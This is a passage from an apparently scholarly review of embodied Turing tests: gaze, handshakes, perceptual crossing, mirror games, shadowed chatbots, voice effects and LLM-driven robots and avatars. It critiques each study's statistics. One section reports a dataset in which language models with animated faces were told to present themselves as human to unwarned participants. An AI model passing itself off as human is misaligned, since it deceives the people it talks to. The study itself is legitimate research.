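The researchers gave three groups different descriptions of the supposed partner. One group heard that the partner was naive, meaning that he did not know about the judgement they had to make and so couldn't help them. These participants answered "human" more often the more the character followed their gaze. The second group heard that the partner was cooperative and that both would earn extra money for correct answers. They answered "human" more often when the character always followed their gaze or always looked away than when it did some of each. The third group heard that the partner was competitive and would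 be paid for tricking them. How often the character followed their gaze made no significant difference to their answers.

These are sensible ways to reason about a person. Someone who wants to be recognised can choose any obvious pattern, such as always following or always looking away, while someone who wants to deceive will avoid patterns. But the character behaved the same way in all three cases, so one that always looked away could seem human or mechanical depending on what people were told about its operator. The evidence is weaker for competition than for cooperation, because the competitive group had only 21 people and the difference between their answers and those of the naive group fell just short of statistical significance.

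Some participants said they had counted how often the character did what they expected of a human. To test whether the results depended on such a deliberate strategy, Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the naive and cooperative versions while participants added up numbers that appeared on the squares. The same patterns emerged. With a naive partner, gaze-following influenced only the participants who answered quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that people automatically expect others to look where they look. That may be right, but splitting the group by speed left only about a dozen people in each half.

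Because no person ever controlled the eyes, this test can't measure how well the judges could tell humans from machines, only how far they leaned towards "human" for each pattern. When participants thought the partner was naive, the pattern they found most human was eyes that followed their own gaze, which a programmer could produce with a single rule.

### Reaction times

Timing was the only bodily cue that Turing's teleprinter conveyed, and *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) tested whether people could use that cue alone to tell a human from a machine. Two participants sat in separate rooms, each beside an iCub, a humanoid robot. Each participant did a joint Simon task with their robot, in which two partners watch the same screen and each presses a button in response to their own signals. Sometimes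 the participant in the other room controlled the robot's button presses remotely, and sometimes a program did. Participants had to judge whether a person or a program was controlling the robot.

The researchers had already measured how quickly and accurately people respond in such tasks. According to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, they made the program by slightly varying this average human profile. Its reaction times stayed within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape from a person's. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* described this as training an artificially intelligent program to pass, though the program needed plausible delays and did not have to learn anything about its partner.

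Participants could tell more often than chance when a person was controlling the robot, but not when the program was. Ciardo and colleagues counted the latter result as a pass.

A pass in this sense is weaker than it sounds, because it is judged on the program's rounds without comparing them with the human's. Suppose judges call the robot human-controlled in 60% of the human's rounds and 50% of the program's. The program passes because the judges' accuracy in its rounds is at chance. But they still say "human" more often when a human is in control, which gives a small positive sensitivity (d′ of about 0.25). Ciardo and colleagues' two results follow this pattern, with accuracy above chance for the person and at chance for the program. The results suggest that people noticed something human in the teleoperated timing that the program lacked, even though they did not recognize the program by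 its absence. Response bias alone would not explain this pattern.

The experiment controls well for appearance, since the robot's face and arms were the same throughout. It also shows how little a body can reveal about what controls it. The robot beside the participant looked like the partner, but a person in another room made half of the decisions.

### Handshakes

A handshake gives the judge more evidence, because both people push and both feel the result. In *One dimensional Turing-like handshake test for motor intelligence*, Karniel, Avraham and colleagues (2010) proposed it as a test of how well a machine controls movement. The judge holds a stylus attached to a small robotic arm, which transmits the movements and forces of another person holding a similar device. A computer can take that person's place. The stylus moves only up and down, and the judge can't feel the other hand's skin,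 warmth or grip.

The judge feels two handshakes and says which is more human. Karniel and colleagues turn the answers into a "model human-likeness grade" from 0 to 1. *Man or Machine?*, a later article from the same research group, compares three ways of doing this. In the pure test, one handshake comes from a person and the other from a computer model. If p is the share of trials in which the judge picks the model,

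grade = 2p, with a maximum of 1

A judge who cannot tell the model from the human picks the model half the time, which gives the model a grade of 1. The grade is capped there because *Man or Machine?* defines the human handshake as the most human possible. Jones and Bergen's results make that definition questionable, because judges picked GPT-4.5 more than half the time and it would still have got a grade of 1.

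The grade is closely related to d′. On the bell-curve model behind that measure,

p = Φ(−d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a share, the reverse of z. The √2 is there because the judge compares two impressions that both vary. A model with a d′ of 1 gets a grade of 0.48, and one with a d′ of 3 gets 0.03. A still cruder model with a d′ of 4 gets 0.005. In 80 trials, judges would pick the better of these last two models about once and the worse one hardly ever, so the test could not say which was better.

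The researchers tried the pure test on three very simple models. The first behaved like a spring, pushing back harder the further the judge moved the handle. The second added a damper, which resists fast movement. The third did not respond to the judge's movements and shook the handle in a random mixture of rhythms, between 1.5 and 2.5 cycles per second. Judges almost always recognised the person, and all three models got grades close to zero.

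The other two versions make the choice harder by spoiling the human handshake. In the noise test, the judge compares the model with a person's handshake that contains a share β of unnatural high-frequency shaking:

force = (1 − β) × human + β × noise

The model's grade is 1 minus the value of β at which the judge picks the model half the time. If a human handshake has to be 30% noise before it feels no better than the model's, the model's grade is 0.7. The weighted test instead mixes the human's force with the model's, which can mislead when a model feels human in a mixture but not by itself.

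Both of these tests ranked the spring last, but they disagreed about which of the other two models was the most human. Each test had only five judges, and *Man or Machine?* suggests that they may have wanted different things from a handshake. Someone who likes to lead may prefer the spring and damper, which only respond, while someone used to following may prefer a hand that moves by itself, even if it doesn't respond to them. If so, human-likeness has more than one dimension, and a single grade depends partly on who the judges were.

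Later models were better, but one of the best was still very simple. *Toward perceiving robots as humans* (Avraham, Nisky and colleagues, 2012) tested three models, and judges rated a machine-learning model and a "tit-for-tat" model as the most human. According to *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021), the tit-for-tat model first passively recorded the judge's motion and then kept replaying it, on the assumption that the judge would go on shaking in the same way. Part of what felt human to the judges was therefore their own replayed movement.

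*Evaluation of the Handshake Turing Test for anthropomorphic Robots* (Stock-Homburg, Peters and colleagues, 2020) moved the test to an android's hand. It mainly examines the hand as hardware for future AI systems, so the judge also assesses the shape and feel that the stylus leaves out.

### Meeting on an invisible line

A replayed movement can look or feel human without responding to anyone. Babies seem to notice the lack of response. *A Minimal Turing Test* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2020) describes an experiment in which babies of two to three months watched their mothers on a screen. The babies made eye contact and exchanged expressions with their mothers when the video was live, but looked puzzled or upset and made less eye contact when it was a recording of the same behaviour.

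Perceptual crossing experiments test whether adults can detect a live partner from very little sensory information. In the original version, two people in separate rooms moved their computer mice along an invisible line. Each felt a touch when they met the other person, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copied the other person's movements elsewhere on the line. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

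Participants were no more likely to click after meeting the person than after meeting the shadow. Most of their clicks were still correct because they met the person more often. When two searching people cross, both feel it and turn back to check, so they keep meeting. When someone crosses the shadow, the person it copies feels nothing and moves on. Neither participant could individually tell the person from the shadow, and their accuracy came from the way their movements interacted. A score based only on correct clicks would have overstated each participant's ability to tell the two apart.

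Barone and colleagues adapted this into a test with one partner at a time. Seventy students moved along a line whose ends joined, and heard a sound whenever they crossed their partner. After each thirty-second round, they answered "person" or "machine" and learned whether they were right. The partner was a live person, a program that swung back and forth regularly, or a recording of someone from an earlier round in which two people had correctly recognised each other. The correct answer for the recording was "machine". In the middle block of rounds, participants could also see both players' positions.

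The shares of rounds in which participants answered "person" were as follows.

| Partner | Sound only | Sound and sight | Sound only, again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live person | 59% | 70% | 56% |
| Recording of a person | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Regular program | 34% | 5% | 30% |

Participants were mostly distinguishing irregular movement from regular movement. They seemed to do well at telling the live person from the regular program, but they called the recording a person at least as often as they did the live partner. When asked how they had decided, only 11% described checking whether the partner responded to them. Calling the recording a person was also reasonable, since a person had made the recorded movements and nobody had told participants that recordings were possible.

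In a second study, Barone and colleagues dropped the regular program and asked 48 participants whether the partner was live or recorded. This time, 65% said they had looked for a response. Looking for one helped only when they could see the line, and they then recognised 73% of the live partners but only 53% of the recordings, which was no better than chance. With sound alone, they did no better than chance on either. Even when participants were completely sure of their answer and could see both players, they recognised only 63% of the recordings.

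A recording can seem to respond because the participant supplies half of the interaction. If you cross a moving partner and turn back to check, you may cross it again, which feels like a response. To rule out this illusion, you have to do something unexpected and see whether the partner's behaviour changes. In an earlier experiment, ten fixed pairs of people tried many times to tell live movement from recorded movement. Four pairs learned to do so after tens of trials by taking turns and signalling to each other.

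Barone and colleagues say that a machine could pass only if it and the judge responded to each other within a short time. This is true when the judge looks for such responses, but their own first study shows that an ordinary judge may pass something that does not respond at all.

### The mirror game

In the mirror game, two people copy each other's movements as if one were the other's reflection. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (Knorr, Bremer and colleagues, 2025) turned the game into a Turing test in virtual reality. The judge wore a headset and saw a plain humanoid figure, which looked the same whether another participant or a computer controlled it. In each trial, the judge used one arm to lead, follow or improvise with the partner. Trials lasted one or two minutes, and the computer controlled the figure in half of them.

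Two neural networks controlled the artificial partner. One had learned to follow a person's movements, and the other to continue a movement plausibly. Their training examples came from an earlier session in which 48 people played the game with each other for a total of about 12 hours. Of these people, 38 returned as judges, so the networks had learned partly from the judges' own play.

The judges identified their partner correctly in about 74% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They mistook the artificial partner for a person in 27% of its trials and a person for the artificial partner in 26%. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and almost no bias, so the judges could tell the two apart moderately well. Accuracy varied widely between judges. Two were always right, and six were wrong in more than half of their trials.

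Knorr and colleagues consider this a success and cite Turing's 70% forecast, but 74% misses that forecast, even though their judges had at most two minutes instead of five. The artificial partner also clearly failed the stricter standard of being indistinguishable from a person. We can't infer much from this result about what a machine could do with more training, since 12 hours of movement is tiny compared with the text that language models learn from.

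The artificial partner's failures show what people are sensitive to. It moved more slowly than people did and could not keep up with rapid changes of speed. When it led, it mostly played back a movement sequence it had prepared, so it hardly adjusted to the person trying to follow it. Waving was especially revealing because a person who sees someone wave expects the next wave and joins in, while the artificial partner copied each one after the same delay. Most judges could not explain how they had decided and said only that something felt "not right".

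During the session, judges correctly identified people more often and the artificial partner less often. Knorr and colleagues think that judges looked for errors at the start and later became absorbed in the game. Fatigue could also explain the missed machines, but not the improvement with people. A growing tendency to answer "human" would produce both changes even if the judges' ability to tell the two apart stayed the same.

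Judges also felt more sympathy for partners they believed to be human, including when that belief was wrong. The belief may have caused the sympathy, or a pleasant round may have caused both.

### Reacting to anything

The mirror game allows any arm movement, but it is still one task. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test with almost no rules. A judge spends one minute with a robot or virtual character, tries anything that does not involve words, and then says whether a person was controlling it. An AI system passes if most judges believe that a person was.

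No AI system has taken part so far. In the only trial, 20 adults met six virtual characters on a large television. One human operator controlled all six through software that tracked the operator's face and upper body. The researchers told the participants that the characters were autonomous and could not process sound. Afterwards, 8 of the 20 said they suspected a person had controlled at least one character, and 9 believed that all six were autonomous. The trial therefore tested how readily judges become suspicious, and could not show how lifelike any machine is.

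If we applied the pass rule anyway, the human operator would have failed. This was mainly because of the instructions, since people had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them. But it also shows that a majority vote means little unless the same judges meet both humans and machines and know that either is possible. Zhang and colleagues recommend this setup for future trials.

The participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same cue. Four suspected that a person controlled the human character because it reacted quickly and a lot. Another thought short reaction times made a character more likely to be autonomous, and one said the reaction times were so uniform that they must be programmed. Network faults caused some of the delays, so a test that does not control for them partly measures the internet connection.

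The six characters looked very different from one another, which changed what people tried. Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues (2024), in *React to This! How Humans Challenge Interactive Agents using Nonverbal Behaviors*, catalogued 1,169 interactions from the same trial, of which participants started 1,111. Most were things people could do to any character, including 107 waves, but 112 made sense only because of the character's form.

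| Character | What people tried |
|---|---|
| Banana | Peeling it, eating it, bending or breaking it |
| Toilet | Flushing it, opening the lid, pulling the paper, sitting on it |
| Fish | Swimming, puffing out their cheeks, telling it to roll over |
| Penguin | Waddling, shivering, praising its scarf or trying to take it off |
| Robot | Dancing like a robot, flapping their ears |
| Human | Touching or praising hair, flexing an arm, tugging a sleeve |

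Participants also tended to give the human character more mentally demanding tasks, because they expected more of it. Nobody suspected that a person was behind the banana or the toilet, perhaps because people expected so little from them. Appearance therefore affects both how difficult a task the judge tries and how much the judge expects in return. Two machines with different bodies may get different results because they faced different tests. Zhang and colleagues advise comparing only characters that look alike, or are at least of the same type.

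Some of the tests people tried were informative. One participant held a hoodie in front of the robot character to block its view. A character that reacts to a wave may be playing an animation that happens to coincide with it, but if its reactions stop when its view is blocked, they probably depend on what it sees.

The operator worked from five short instructions: mirror greetings, look where the person points, pretend that mock physical contact is real, act hurt or angry when attacked, and look around when nothing is happening. A programmer could easily copy these rules, but recognising the behaviour that should trigger each one is much harder, since participants produced 188 distinct actions. A shrug with raised eyebrows meant "I don't know", but a shrug held for a long time with a delighted face meant "ta-da!" One participant expressed "I like you" by pointing twice and making a heart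 with the hands, and a system that answered each gesture separately would have missed the combined meaning.

### How much the judge can try

Simple methods seemed most human in the tests that gave judges the fewest ways to act. In the gaze test, participants could only look left or right, and the character that seemed most human followed a single rule. In the invisible-line test, a recording seemed as human as a live partner. In the mirror game, judges could speed up or start waving, and they identified the artificial partner about three times in four. The comparison is loose because the machines and the standards of success also differed, but it agrees with French's view that the typed test gets its power from what the judge thinks to ask.

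These tests measure responsiveness and humanlikeness, which do not always occur together. A machine is responsive if its behaviour depends on what the judge does, and humanlike if its behaviour fits what the judge expects from a person. The recording seemed human without responding. The character that always looked away responded perfectly, but people who thought their partner was naive found it less human than one that followed their gaze. Neither property requires much understanding. A ball thrown against a wall responds reliably, and a program can seem human by pausing for a plausible time.

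People can also mistake a machine for a human partner even though they work less well with it. *Man or Machine?* describes an experiment by Reed and Peshkin in which people did a physical task with a robotic partner and reported that they had been working with a human, but performed worse than pairs of people did.

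## The same words from a screen, a person or a robot

Tests like the mirror game keep the body the same and change who controls it. Some researchers instead keep the source of the words the same and change how they deliver them, using text on a screen, a voice, an animated face or a living person.

### A chatbot with a human body

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) gave a chatbot a human body by having a person say its words aloud. They call this an echoborg. It relies on speech shadowing, in which someone repeats what they hear with a delay as short as a few hundred milliseconds. The psychologist Stanley Milgram used the technique in the late 1970s to make one person speak another's words. He once had 11- and 12-year-old children speak his answers while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers seemed to notice.

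In most of the echoborg trials the words came from Cleverbot, a chatbot that bases its replies on earlier conversations with people online. In face-to-face conversations, a hidden microphone picked up the participant's words. A researcher in another room typed them into the chatbot and read the reply into a second microphone. The shadower, a graduate student sitting about six feet from the participant, heard the reply through a concealed earpiece and repeated it, but she controlled her own gaze and gestures. Because of the relay, she took four to six seconds on average to start answering in the trials that the researchers timed.

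The first experiment was a Turing test with 41 interrogators. Each typed messages to a chatbot and a person for ten minutes, then said which was the person and rated how humanlike both seemed on a scale from 1 to 10. Twenty-one interrogators read the replies on a screen. The other 20 heard them from two shadowers sitting side by side, one speaking for the chatbot and one for the person. The interrogators knew that the shadowers were only repeating words.

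| | Text | Spoken by shadowers |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogators who picked the person | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 7.67 | 7.55 |
| Chatbot's human-likeness | 2.14 | 4.05 |
| Person's human-likeness | 8.76 | 8.15 |

The human body almost doubled the chatbot's rating, but the interrogators still recognised it. Two mistakes in 20 trials are too few to distinguish from chance. The forced choice between two players rules out response bias. But Cleverbot was so easy to spot in text that the experiment cannot show whether a body would help a program that converses well.

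Corti and Gillespie suggest that the body matters less as the conversation gets better, because the person's rating did not rise when a shadower spoke the words. But the person already had 8.76 out of 10 in text, which left little room for improvement. To test the idea properly, researchers would need several chatbots of different quality, including some that people often take for human.

### Guessing who chose the words

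In the second experiment, 58 participants each talked to one partner for ten minutes. The researchers told them that the partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot while making up the words. In fact, the words always came from Cleverbot. Everyone spoke aloud, but 30 read the replies on a screen and 28 heard them from a shadower.

Among those who read the replies, 11 of 30 thought a person was pretending. Among those who sat opposite the shadower, 22 of 28 thought so. Corti and Gillespie report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not, so

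odds face to face = 22 / 6 = 3.67

odds in text = 11 / 19 = 0.58

odds ratio = (22 × 19) / (6 × 11) = 6.33

The share of people who believed the author was human rose from 37% to 79%, so they were a little over twice as likely to believe it. The ratio does not mean that they were six times as likely.

Corti and Gillespie explain the result by salience, meaning that when the words are ambiguous, people rely on whatever is most noticeable, in this case a human being. The woman's body also influenced the participants by giving them misleading evidence that she was choosing her own words. They could not see her earpiece and nobody had told them about it, so that was a sensible conclusion.

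No one in this experiment pretended to be a chatbot. So, like the gaze test by Pfeiffer and colleagues, it measures only how much people favoured one answer, not whether a body makes it harder to distinguish a chatbot from a person imitating one.

In the third experiment, the researchers told 41 participants that the study was about how strangers talk when they first meet, and that their partner was another participant. They did not mention chatbots. The partner's words came from Cleverbot or from one of two prize-winning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who had read the replies (67%) said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met a shadower (15%).

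However, 15 of the 20 suspected that the shadower was acting or giving scripted answers. When they guessed the purpose of the study, some thought it was about talking to shy people, and others thought of autism or a speech impairment. They had noticed that something was wrong with the conversation but looked for explanations that would apply to a person.

Average human-likeness ratings did not really differ between text (2.95) and face-to-face conversation (2.70). People who had spent ten minutes with a human, and mostly believed that she was responsible for her own behaviour, rated her near the "mechanical and computer-like" end of the scale. They also felt less comfortable, averaging 3.44 out of 10 compared with 5.52 for those who read the replies. Eeriness ratings hardly differed.

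Different expectations may explain why the human body raised the chatbot's rating in the first experiment but not in the third. The interrogators in the first experiment knew that one player was a chatbot, so a human voice and face could have made it seem better than they expected. In the third, participants expected an ordinary stranger and met someone who kept losing track of the conversation. Corti and Gillespie give a similar explanation for the discomfort. But each group had only about 20 people, so chance could also explain some of the difference between the experiments.

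### Adding only a voice

An echoborg adds a voice, a face, gestures and physical presence together, so its effects could come from any of them. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, separated the voice from the face. They had people make short pitches explaining why an employer should hire them. Some evaluators watched a pitch on video, some only listened to it, and others read it. The evaluators in the first experiments imagined they were employers, and those in the last were professional recruiters.

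Evaluators who heard a candidate's pitch rated the candidate as more intelligent, competent and thoughtful than evaluators who read it did, and were more interested in hiring them. Adding video to the audio made no further difference. Schroeder and Epley also tested pitches that candidates had written, in case the spoken ones had fared worse on the page only because transcribed speech looks clumsy. Evaluators still judged the candidates more favorably when they heard the pitches read aloud, first by trained actors and then by untrained adults.

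These candidates were all human, but a voice also affects whether people think a human wrote something. People are more likely to attribute a computer-generated script to a person when they hear it in a human voice than when they read it. They are also more likely to mistake a person's words for a machine's when they see only the text.

A synthetic voice has a smaller effect. In Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, 1,485 American adults put 20 ready-made questions about topics such as cooking and medication to what they thought was a working AI system. The answers were written in advance and always appeared as text, and about half of the participants also heard a computer voice read them aloud.

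The voice raised the system's overall score for human-like qualities by about half a point on a scale with a maximum of 25. People who heard it also rated the system as slightly more competent and more humanlike, but these two effects were no longer clear once Cohn and colleagues allowed for education, gender and ethnicity. The effect on perceived accuracy was more robust. Participants rated identical answers as more accurate when they heard them as well as read them. The voice gave them no information about whether two drugs were safe to take together, so the system's physical representation clearly influenced their judgment.

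The effect of the voice is far smaller than the difference between the youngest adults and the rest. People aged 18 to 26 gave the system noticeably lower ratings, with or without a voice. A voice can make a system seem more competent, but participants who heard it were also more likely to mention robots or machines when they explained whether the system was like a real person.

### Language models that speak

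Cohn and colleagues' participants could not talk to the system. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that hold spoken conversations, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight people from ten countries and regions talked to the systems in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers also collected conversations between two people. Then 397 judges listened to recordings online, in English or Chinese, and said whether the second speaker was human or a machine.

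None of the systems came close to passing. Judges called them human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system, but recognised human speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. On the recordings the researchers set aside for testing, judges called 70% of the human speakers and 16% of the machines human. This gives a d′ of about 1.5, meaning they could tell the two apart fairly well, and a c of about 0.2, meaning they leaned slightly towards "machine".

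The researchers had made the task easier for the machines. They told some of the systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother, and discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine. They also evened out the pauses and removed many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, which most of the systems could not do. Timing and interruption therefore contributed little to the result, although both might expose a machine in a live conversation.

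Other people rated the recordings on 18 qualities to find out what distinguished the systems from humans. The systems were close to humans in logic and in remembering what the speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, emphasis and emotion, and rarely hesitated or said "um". They also agreed and apologised too readily. One, for example, reacted to a plan to spend five days in Korea as if it were a brilliant idea.

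Some of these faults would be just as visible in text. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in Jones and Bergen's typed games, so its voice may not explain its failure in speech. Li and colleagues also recorded speech software performing scripts, some adapted from real human conversations. Judges called these recordings human 36% of the time, more often than most of the conversational systems but far less often than real people. This suggests that both the words and the way of speaking affected the judgments.

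The basic sound of the voice is probably not the problem. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners could not reliably tell AI-generated voices from recordings of people. They tended to judge clones of a particular person's voice to be human. But they heard only isolated recordings. In conversation, a speaker also has to sound interested at the right moment and stress the word that answers the question, which a realistic voice doesn't guarantee.

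Conversely, people can mistake human speech for a machine's when they read it without hearing the voice. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, people read transcripts of real telephone calls and judged whether a human or a language model had produced them. They called only 14 of 49 openings human (29%), compared with 32 of 50 longer excerpts (64%). The openings may have looked artificial because telephone greetings are formulaic. Nobody judged the same calls as audio, so we can't tell how much the missing voices mattered.

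Li and colleagues collected their judgements by September 2025, and voice systems have improved since then. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) mentions OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, which can listen and speak at the same time and cope with interruptions. The 7% to 31% range is therefore a poor guide to how a current system would do. Judges may also be improving as they become more familiar with AI, since the most familiar were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%.

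### Avatars on video calls

Video adds a face, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 video calls between a person and a language model with an animated human face and a synthetic voice. The models included GPT-4o, Llama-4 and GPT-5.4-mini, all instructed to present themselves as human. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand they would be talking to an AI.

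After the call, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that their partner was an AI, and another 13% said it took them up to 30 seconds. Only 1% said they had never realised. The signs they mentioned most often were unnatural movement, the tone or pattern of the voice, and facial expression. Some found the avatar too perfect or noticed that its lips did not match the words. Participants rated the conversation as very realistic more often than the voice or the picture.

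The figure of 80.5%, which is based on people's recollections of whether they noticed, is probably too high. Barrington and colleagues asked people how long it took them to realise that they were talking to an AI agent, so participants learned the answer from the question. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they had been fooled. No participant talked to a real person over the same system, so we do not know how many would have mistaken a human with a bad connection for an avatar, and we cannot calculate sensitivity.

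Even with these reservations, the results for the avatars contrast sharply with those for the echoborg. Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose were far worse at conversation than these language models, yet only 15% of the people who met a shadower sensed a machine. The delays were similar in the two studies. The avatars took an average of 3.8 seconds to start replying, whereas people talking face to face usually take about a quarter of a second. Participants who met a slow, odd human explained her behaviour as shyness or acting, while some who met an avatar listed the delay among the signs that it was a machine. The comparison is rough, because the two studies asked different questions eleven years apart, and by 2026 people knew that AI-generated faces existed.

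Recorded video is harder to judge than a live call. In *Avatar V* (2026), people saw a real video of someone talking beside an AI-generated version and picked the real one 77.8% of the time, which is a d′ of about 1.1 on the bell-curve model. *Avatar V* also reports that at least one of three judges chose the generated video in 61.1% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if three judges each make independent mistakes 22.2% of the time, at least one will be wrong in 53% of cases. The test also required no conversation, so an avatar that froze when asked a question could do just as well.

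### A robot with two kinds of operator

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had either a language model or a person control a physical robot called IVO, which had two arms and could move around the room. GPT-4o-mini chose the robot's replies and actions for 17 participants, and a person did so remotely for the other 17. Participants knew that either was possible.

Each participant had four interactions with the robot. In two, they asked it for information about a university building, and in the other two they decided whether to give it a small package to deliver. The robot did each task once while staying in place and once while approaching and following the person. After every interaction the participant said whether the operator was an AI or a human, so there were 68 judgements for each type of operator.

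| Operator | Called human | Called AI | Share called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 18 | 50 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 53 | 22.1% |

Participants were right in 71 of 136 cases, or 52%. Accuracy alone would suggest that they were simply guessing, but someone who tosses a coin answers "AI" half the time, and these participants did so in 76% of cases. Using the measures of sensitivity and response bias introduced for the text-only test, with H = 0.265 and F = 0.221,

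d′ = z(0.265) − z(0.221) = −0.63 + 0.77 = 0.14

c = −(−0.63 − 0.77) / 2 = 0.70

The participants could barely tell the operators apart and strongly tended to answer "AI". Hriscu and colleagues also found that participants misidentified the human operators 50 times and the language model 15 times. The tendency to answer "AI" accounts for this difference, because anyone who usually gives that answer will misidentify humans more often than the model, even if they pay no attention to the robot.

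The estimate of d′ is less certain than it would be with 136 independent judgements, because each participant judged the same operator type four times and probably tended to repeat an answer. If all the judgements were independent, the results would fit a true d′ between about −0.3 and 0.6. In the worst case, if each person's four answers carried no more information than one, the range would be about −0.8 to 1.1. A d′ of 1.1 would be a moderate ability to tell the operators apart, so the study does not establish that people can't do it. The tendency to answer "AI" is more certain, since c stays above zero even in the worst case.

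The researchers may have removed a useful cue by delaying the language model's replies. The human operators needed time to type, so to make the model equally slow, the researchers held back each of its replies for one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character of input, or about 13 seconds for 40 characters. Participants gave slow responses as a reason for 70 of their 103 "AI" verdicts (68%) and 20 of their 33 "human" verdicts (61%), so slowness by itself does not seem to explain why they favoured "AI".

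The human operators may have sounded like machines for other reasons. They spoke through the same synthetic voice as the language model. They were also told to answer questions only from a document about the building, and their replies were even more formal than the model's. Only two people operated the robot, one for 12 participants and the other for 5, so their personal styles could have affected the result considerably.

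When giving information, the human operators averaged 10 to 12 exchanges per conversation, while the language model averaged fewer than six. Participants could hardly use this difference to identify the operator, because each of them met only one type and had nothing to compare it with. A three-party test like Jones and Bergen's would have given them a better chance.

Hriscu and colleagues also conclude that the language model's made-up answers revealed it as an AI. But participants correctly identified it about as often when it invented information (six of eight interactions, or 75%) as they did overall (53 of 68, or 78%).

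This experiment mainly compared the words of GPT-4o-mini with those of two people, so it tested the body less than it first appears to. The operator decided what the robot said and when it took the package, but the same software produced the robot's voice and movements whether the operator was a person or GPT-4o-mini. A human operator could not make the robot hesitate or reach for the package in a more human way. Participants could see the robot's body throughout but could not tell from it who was in control, so they unsurprisingly did equally well whether the robot stayed still or moved around.

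The robot may still have contributed to the lean towards "AI", since it looked and sounded like a machine. The experiment can't show this either, because it didn't test whether people would call more of the same operators human over plain text.

### Separating the body from the words

A test can include a body without measuring what the body contributes. The meaning of the result depends on what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

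| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| A written job pitch, read silently or spoken | Words | Human voice |
| Prepared answers, with or without speech | Words | Synthetic voice |
| A chatbot by text or through a shadower | Program | Voice, face, gestures and presence |
| Spoken conversations with people or AI systems | Topics and some opening lines | Words and way of speaking |
| A robot with a human or AI operator | Voice and movement software | Choice of words and actions |

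People may be more polite to a shadower than to a screen, or ask about different things, and the same chatbot will then give different replies. Some of the effect of the human body in the echoborg experiments could therefore have come from a change in the conversation. The studies of job pitches and prepared answers avoid this problem because their words were fixed, but nobody could ask a question or test a reply.

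Hamada and Gu discuss the same choice in describing Deskmate, a tool that adds an animated character to an existing voice service such as ChatGPT's. Deskmate moves the character's mouth by analysing the sound of the service's voice, and does not change the voice or the replies. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no character, a motionless one or one whose mouth moves. Hamada and Gu have not yet used it to measure how the character affects people's judgements.

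An experiment of this kind estimates the total effect of showing the character, including any changes in what people say to it and how it replies. To find the direct effect of the character, researchers have to fix the conversation, for example by playing everyone the same recording. They can't get the same result afterwards by comparing only people who had equally interesting conversations, because random assignment doesn't make those groups alike. Suppose the character makes quiet people more talkative. A quiet person who saw it might then have as lively a conversation as a naturally talkative person who did not, and comparing those two would confuse the effect of the character with a difference in personality.

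The purpose of the test determines which effect matters. Someone choosing between a voice assistant and a robot for a hotel lobby needs to know the total effect, because guests will talk to them differently. The direct effect matters when the question is whether a face makes the same answer seem more intelligent.

Neither effect shows whether a body makes a machine harder to distinguish from a person. To test that, judges have to meet both human and machine speakers through text, voice and robot, so that researchers can calculate d′ and c separately for each. Corti and Gillespie's first experiment came closest, because it presented both a person and a chatbot through text and through shadowers, but the chatbot was too weak for the body to make a measurable difference. Repeating the experiment with a current language model would be much more informative, because many interrogators would be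 unsure which player was the person from text alone.

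## How presence and appearance change perceived intelligence

To test whether a face makes the same answer seem more intelligent, researchers have to measure how intelligent people think a system is. They usually give participants a questionnaire after they talk with the system or watch a video of it at work. The questionnaire measures perceived intelligence, which may differ from what the system can do.

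### Questionnaires for rating robots

Godspeed, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, is one of the most widely used questionnaires in research on human-robot interaction (HRI). According to the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), it has 24 items, each a scale from 1 to 5 between two opposites. Five items measure perceived intelligence: incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent and foolish/sensible. The rest cover anthropomorphism (how human the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability and perceived safety.

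The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, measures competence, warmth and discomfort. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists six words for competence: capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent and knowledgeable. It defines competence as the ability to help or harm. *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* uses a newer scale, the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES), which groups "intelligent" with "rational", "intentional" and "conscious" under agency.

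The three scales sort the same words differently.

| Word | Godspeed | RoSAS | HRIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Perceived intelligence | Competence | – |
| Intelligent | Perceived intelligence | – | Agency |
| Responsive | Animacy | Competence | – |
| Interactive | Animacy | Competence | – |
| Conscious | Anthropomorphism | – | Agency |

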